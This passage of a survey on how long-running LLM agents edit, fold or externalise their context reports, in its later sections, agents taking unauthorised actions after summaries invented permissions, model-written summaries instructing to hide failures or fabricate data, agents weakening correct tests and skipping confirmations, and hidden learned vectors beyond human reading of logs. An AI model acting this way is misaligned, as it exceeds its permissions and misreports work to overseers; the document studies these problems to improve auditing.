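2. For each segment, it reconstructs the exact context that the agent had at the start.
3. It trains only on what the agent wrote in that segment, including the edit that ends it.
4. It gives every segment the advantage of the whole run, computed by comparison with other runs on the same task, as in GRPO.

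The update then has the same form as in GRPO, with the rebuilt context in place of the question. The text only grows within a segment, so standard training software can handle it.

The method matches each decision to the right context but doesn't identify which edit mattered. In a successful run with three edits, all four segments get the same credit, even if one edit deleted something valuable that the agent had to search for again. Suppose a careless kind of deletion lowers the chance of success from 60% to 55%, because the missing detail matters only occasionally and many steps later. The difference would reach two standard errors only after roughly 780 runs with that deletion and 780 without it. Zhang, Shu and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may delete information that becomes relevant later, and that the training treats all edits as equally important.

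### Context-Folding: keeping only the result of a side task

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent two operations. "Branch" opens a side task with its own instructions, such as finding where a program defines a function. "Return" ends the side task with a message about the outcome. The program running the agent then removes the side task's steps from the context, and the main thread continues with the message. The agent can't open one side task inside another, but the models in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) can, and they see only the innermost task at any time.

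Reward for the final result was not enough to teach good use of these operations. Agents did long searches in the main thread until they ran out of room, or finished a side task and carried on working inside it. The researchers added three penalties:

- −1 for text in the main thread once it fills more than half the available context, except for turns that open a side task
- −0.2 for text in a side task if another model judges that the agent strayed from its instructions
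- −1 for a failed tool call

The algorithm adds the penalty to the run's reward of 0 or 1 and keeps the total between 0 and 1. Penalties therefore change nothing in a failed run, where the reward is already 0. In a successful run, the penalty for an overlong main thread reduces its reward to 0, the same as in a failed run. If half the runs on a task succeed, successful text normally has an advantage of +1, but the penalty lowers this to −1 for an overlong main thread and to +0.6 for a side task that strayed.

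Sun and colleagues trained a 36-billion-parameter model this way. It solved 62.0% of the research questions in BrowseComp-Plus and 58.0% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 56.7% and 56.4% when they trained it without the penalties. An agent trained on the same data that kept up to 327,000 tokens of history instead of folding scored 54.0% and 57.4%, so folding was clearly better for research but made almost no difference for software. On research questions, the folding agent processed more than 100,000 tokens in total, but its main thread averaged under 8,000.

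The folding agent had a shorter context but made more tool calls on software problems, 96.5 per task against 55.4 for the agent with the long history. Training also needed a second model to judge the side tasks. These results partly support Harutyunyan and colleagues, since designers had to specify what tidy work looks like. But reward for results alone still improved the folding agent's scores, from 42.0% to 56.7% on the research questions.

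### Recursive Language Models: leaving the source outside the context

The Recursive Language Models of Zhang, Kraska and Khattab avoid deleting context by storing the entire input as a Python variable. The model receives only the input's length, its first few words and instructions for accessing it. It then writes code to search the input, split it into pieces, send pieces to other copies of a language model and store their answers in more variables. Only a short extract of anything the code prints enters the model's context, so the model can work through millions of tokens without reading them all in one context.

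Most of the experiments used existing models with instructions but no special training. The table gives results with GPT-5 as the main model. One test asks questions about 1,000 documents, and the other requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a list.

| Method | Questions about 1,000 documents (accuracy) | Comparing pairs (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise whenever the context is full | 70.5% | 0.1 |
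| Coding agent with the input in a file | 94.0% | 4.8 |
| Recursive model that can't call other models | 88.0% | 43.9 |
| Recursive model that can | 91.3% | 58.0 |

The summarising agent used the much smaller GPT-5-nano to write its summaries, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it. Keeping the source outside the context explains most of the gain on questions about documents, since an ordinary coding agent did just as well. Calls to other models mattered more for the pairs.

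The average cost on the document questions was $0.99, compared with $0.57 for the summarising agent. Costs varied widely because some runs made many calls without finding an answer. Qwen3-Coder, a weaker main model, made frequent coding errors, so deeper levels of calls sometimes lowered its scores.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of a larger model working this way, which improved the smaller model's scores by a median of 28%. In a separate test, reinforcement learning on inputs of 64,000 tokens improved a small model's results on inputs of a million tokens.

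### From a wrong birth year to a wrong answer

In one failure that Zhang, Shu and colleagues report, the agent had to name an American actress and singer, born in 1956, who recorded "Something There", a song from *Beauty and the Beast*.

The agent searched several times and found the film's original singers, Paige O'Hara and Robby Benson. It then wrote a note and deleted seven records. Under the heading for facts, it listed O'Hara's birth year as 1954 and Benson's as 1955, and added that no evidence supported a singer born in 1956. Under the heading for assumptions, it wrote that Toni Braxton, who had appeared in *Beauty and the Beast*, might have covered the song. It then concluded that Braxton "must be the intended answer" and confidently gave a wrong answer.

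The paper attributes the error to the invented link to Braxton. But O'Hara was born in 1956, so the wrong birth year had already ruled out the right answer. After the deletion, the agent had no search result in view that could correct it. A reader of the note could see that Braxton was a guess, because the agent had labelled it as one, but the birth year looked like an established fact. The published example includes the note but not the deleted records, so we can't tell whether the agent misread a correct page or copied a wrong one.

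The same mistake would have different effects in the other designs. MEM1 would automatically lose the search results within a turn or two. A folding agent could make the mistake in a side task and return only the wrong year. A Recursive Language Model could also get a wrong year from another model, but it could look up the search results again if they were stored in a variable. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) argues more generally that an error in a summary becomes permanent when the archive holds the summary but not the original.

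### Are the notes faithful?

We could test whether the wrong year caused the wrong answer by correcting the year in the note and rerunning the agent from that point. Chu did a similar experiment with false statements about permissions, using small open models and invented office and coding tasks. A ledger recorded what each agent was allowed to do. Partway through a task, the agent wrote a summary. The program then dropped everything else, including the user's request, and a fresh copy of the model continued from the summary.

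Two AI readers checked summaries that a simple filter had flagged. On new tasks, they confirmed an unsupported restriction in 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of another's, and a false permission in 0.1% and 1.3% respectively. The true rates may be higher, since the readers saw only flagged summaries. In a sample of 60 cases, a human reader agreed with the AI readers 78% of the time and found more errors than they did.

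Chu then replaced each false sentence with neutral filler and ran the agent again. Agents took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs with the false permissions, 7 when these were replaced, and 25 when other sentences were replaced instead. Agents with the full history took no unauthorised actions. In one case, a person had approved a change and later withdrawn the approval, but the summary included only the approval, and the agent went ahead in two of four runs. The results are fairly good evidence that false permissions affect behaviour. However, Chu combined two sets of results after seeing them, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs.

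The evidence on invented restrictions is weaker. In the test Chu planned in advance, agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the false restriction and 119 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. When Chu replaced the restriction with the true permission, which deletion alone doesn't give the agent, the figure fell to 43.

Chu also describes two reports from OpenAI on summaries that models wrote during reinforcement learning. Some summaries contained instructions to hide failures or to make up missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and said that better grading lowered the rate in later training.

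Summaries can also have too little influence. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that reuse lessons from earlier tasks. Replacing full records of past attempts with irrelevant ones usually hurt performance a lot. Replacing summarised lessons with irrelevant text or meaningless symbols often made little difference, even for agents that had only the lessons. Removing the lessons did lower those agents' scores, so the lessons may have helped for reasons unrelated to their content. Zhao and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean something closer to causal dependence. An agent that has deleted the details of its current task probably depends more on its notes, because it can't find those details anywhere else.

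Even an accurate note can cause harm if an agent applies it too widely. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang and Fernández Fisac (2026) tested six frontier models that keep notes between sessions. After users asked agents to skip confirmation during minor coding chores, the agents also skipped it in simulated high-stakes tasks. Notes from legitimate repairs to outdated software tests also led agents to weaken correct tests.

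These studies didn't test MEM1, MemAct or the folding agent, so we don't know how often those agents' notes are false.

### What a log needs to contain

Edited contexts can be much more useful to a reader than full transcripts. MemAct's notes average roughly 160 to 200 tokens, with separate headings for the goal, the facts, the next step and any assumptions. By contrast, many of the records from the Hugging Face attack were too long for the investigators to read themselves. A note also shows what the agent considered worth keeping, which a transcript doesn't.

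A reader needs the text that the agent deleted to check a note. A complete log would save each deleted record and its identifier, the note that replaced it, and the exact context behind each later action. A reader could then trace O'Hara's birth year back to a search result to find where the error began. Training MemAct already requires rebuilding these contexts, and text takes up little storage, so keeping them should be practical. Reading them all would bring back the original problem of length, but a reader could look up only the claims that influenced an important decision.

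A text log may not show everything that future agents carry forward. *REMORY* (2026) adds a sequence of learned vectors after the written summary to help the model continue as if it still had the full history. This improved the results of two recent open models on long tasks. However, the agent then carries forward information that a person can't find by reading its summary.
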